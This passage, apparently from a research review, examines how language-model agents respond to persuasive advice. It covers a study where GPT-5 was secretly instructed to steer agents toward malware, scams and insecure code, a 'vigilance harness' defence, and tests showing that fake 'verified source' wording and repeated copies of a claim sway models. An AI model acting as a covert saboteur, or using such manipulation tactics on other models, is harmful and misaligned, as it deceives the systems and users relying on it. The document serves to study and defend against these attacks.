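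Wu and colleagues suspect that other details in the transcripts distract the models, and they found that the models agreed better with the rational model on short transcripts than on long ones. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because six of its 24 correlations are zero to more than a dozen decimal places, which usually means that one of the two sets of numbers didn't vary.

The collapse in correlation is also weaker evidence of gullibility than it appears. In the credit card scenario, the bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000 while the card stayed the same. On YouTube, every presenter was paid, so incentives varied much less, and the products differed. A careful viewer would base much of a rating on what the segment said about the product, which alone would lower the correlation. The experiment had no human raters for comparison and no independent measure of product quality.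 A model could have marked down all 300 products by the same sensible amount and still produced a correlation near zero. The experiment does show that results from tidy vignettes can't be assumed to carry over to real advertising.

All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the reasoning models were among the first of their kind, so the finding that reasoning reduces vigilance may not apply to current systems.

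### An adviser who wants the task to fail

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in October 2026 and had them act on advice instead of rating it. The six models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model worked as an agent on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that carried real viruses, picking the best deal from four listings that included a real scam, and choosing the only one of four code changes that fixed a security flaw.

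A second model, GPT-5, sent the agent messages. GPT-5 had the right answer and hidden instructions either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice. The agent was told only that an outside adviser was making a suggestion.

Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71 percent of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91 percent, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points on average. Every model's success rate fell with malicious advice, from a drop of 27.8 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 48.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the coding tasks. These individual figures are rough because there were only four website tasks and ten of each other kind, but the overall drop is far too large to be due to chance.

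The agents could often tell that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones +0.54. The researchers conclude that the agents fail because they trust advice naively, not because they can't evaluate it. The averages fit that conclusion, but they could still include quite a few bad suggestions that the agents misjudged, and asking for a rating may itself make a model examine the advice more closely.

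### A remedy that mostly ignores the adviser

Robinson and colleagues' remedy, called a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's persuasion away from the decision by making three separate queries to the model. In the first, the model extracts the action that the adviser wants. In the second, it rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, giving a value v between −1 and 1. In the third, it chooses an action without any advice.

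The harness then updates λ, here an estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of such a rating from a benevolent adviser, applies Bayes' rule, and moves λ part of the way to the result. If the adviser and the agent disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, the agent's estimated success rate when working alone.

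With the researchers' settings, the first update for a positive rating simplifies to:

λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × v²

The average rating for helpful advice, 0.54, raises λ only to 0.57. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time on its own would reject that advice. It would accept a first suggestion only if it rated the suggestion above about 0.89. The agent makes only one decision in each shopping or code task, so λ cannot rise further if it resets for each task.

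The results show the cost. Combining the researchers' averages gives these approximate success rates:

| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| A warning that the advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
| No adviser at all | 71% | 71% |

The harness recovers most of the points lost to malicious advice but keeps only about 3 of the 20 points that helpful advice adds. An agent that ignored all advice would do about equally well. The abstract's claim that the harness retains the benefit of positive influence is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A lower τ would make the agent heed more advice but also expose it to more bad advice. The harness records its value estimates, which a user can inspect.

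### Sabotage and salesmanship

The vendor in the washing machine example wants to sell A whether or not it suits the buyer, so his advice is right when A happens to be the better machine. Robinson and colleagues' malicious adviser, however, knew the best answer and argued against it every time. The rational model can't describe this adviser, because its λ goes no lower than 0 and someone who wants the listener to lose would need a negative λ.

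The saboteur can be easier to catch because its advice leads to a virus, a scam or a security hole, which a model can find by inspecting the destination. A solar module's data sheet that overstates power by 1.2 percent contains nothing odd. The harness's value query would probably rate "buy this module" highly, and correctly so if the module is good, but the inflated figure would still enter the user's calculations unchanged. A model also loses little by distrusting a saboteur, whereas it loses useful facts if it ignores a vendor.

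The 40.6-point drop shows how readily agents follow an adviser whose motives they don't know, so it is weak evidence of how far they would discount advice from a vendor whose motives are obvious.

### Deference to official-sounding sources

Other tests vary the source's apparent authority instead of its incentives. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the ones each model had answered correctly, adding "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. This note flipped between 45 and 88 percent of the correct answers in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the five open models, a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and the "verified" wording the most, so the note's tone mattered, not just its presence.

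Most of the models deferred more often to the source than to a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. In the open models, Kumar and Chopra identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with a source's endorsement, and a similar pattern for a user's, and removed each in turn. In three models, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user pattern cut it by at most 11. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave its deference to documents largely intact.

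Some deference is reasonable, since a verified source is usually more reliable than a half-remembered fact. But anyone can use the word "verified", including a vendor on its own sales page, and the label doesn't show who did the verifying or what they stood to gain. An invented claim of clinical evidence had a similar effect in the skincare experiment described earlier.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how models handle disagreement between two sources. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts, and government agencies ranked first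 overall.

That ranking makes sense for a date of birth, because a civil registry gains nothing by getting it wrong, but it could do harm when the question is about economic growth, because the government has a stake in the answer. A ranking by type of source does not account for d. Schuster and colleagues themselves caution that institutions "can be captured and lobbied".

The ranking was also easy to overturn by repetition. When the same social media account's table appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. Showing one copy from each of two accounts had about the same effect, shifting the preference by 34 points on average. But when the researchers listed both accounts above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of accounts that agreed. This is a weakness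 when a model reads a network of paid articles, which can contain many copies of a claim but few independent sources.

Telling models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training one small model and adding a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 79 percent in one comparison. Models' answers about whom they trust were an unreliable guide to their behavior, since in 38 of 195 comparisons a model had not followed the source it called more credible.

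### Skew with no speaker attached

All these experiments show the model the claim, and most also give it a reason to trust or doubt the claim, such as a bonus, a warning or an official title. That design suits a study of retrieval. But when a model answers a question about a module's power from memory, there is no recommendation to reason backwards from and no λ to estimate.

The tests deliberately exclude knowledge that models learned in training. Wu and colleagues hid the brand names, and Schuster and colleagues invented the people and products. These were good ways to isolate how a model responds to a source, but a model could pass every test and still repeat claims it learned from many vendors' pages when asked a question with no source attached.

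Models do store attitudes to publishers. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of news articles and changed only the name at the top. One model's odds that the source was credible were about 550 to 1 in favour when the name was *The New York Times* and about 100 to 1 against when it was the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of the eight outlets mostly matched professional ratings, though it placed the *Daily Mail* too high. Like the source tags used in training experiments, these attitudes indicate which publishers to trust but not the direction in which each publisher's figures lean.

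The tests also provide little evidence about selective reporting. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

A model can ignore a biased source and still give a biased answer if its training data had the same bias. Suppose a module's true power is 100, a new sales page gives 110, and the model's estimate, learned from years of similar pages, is 105. If the model recognises the seller's interest and ignores the page, it will still answer 105, which is 5 too high.
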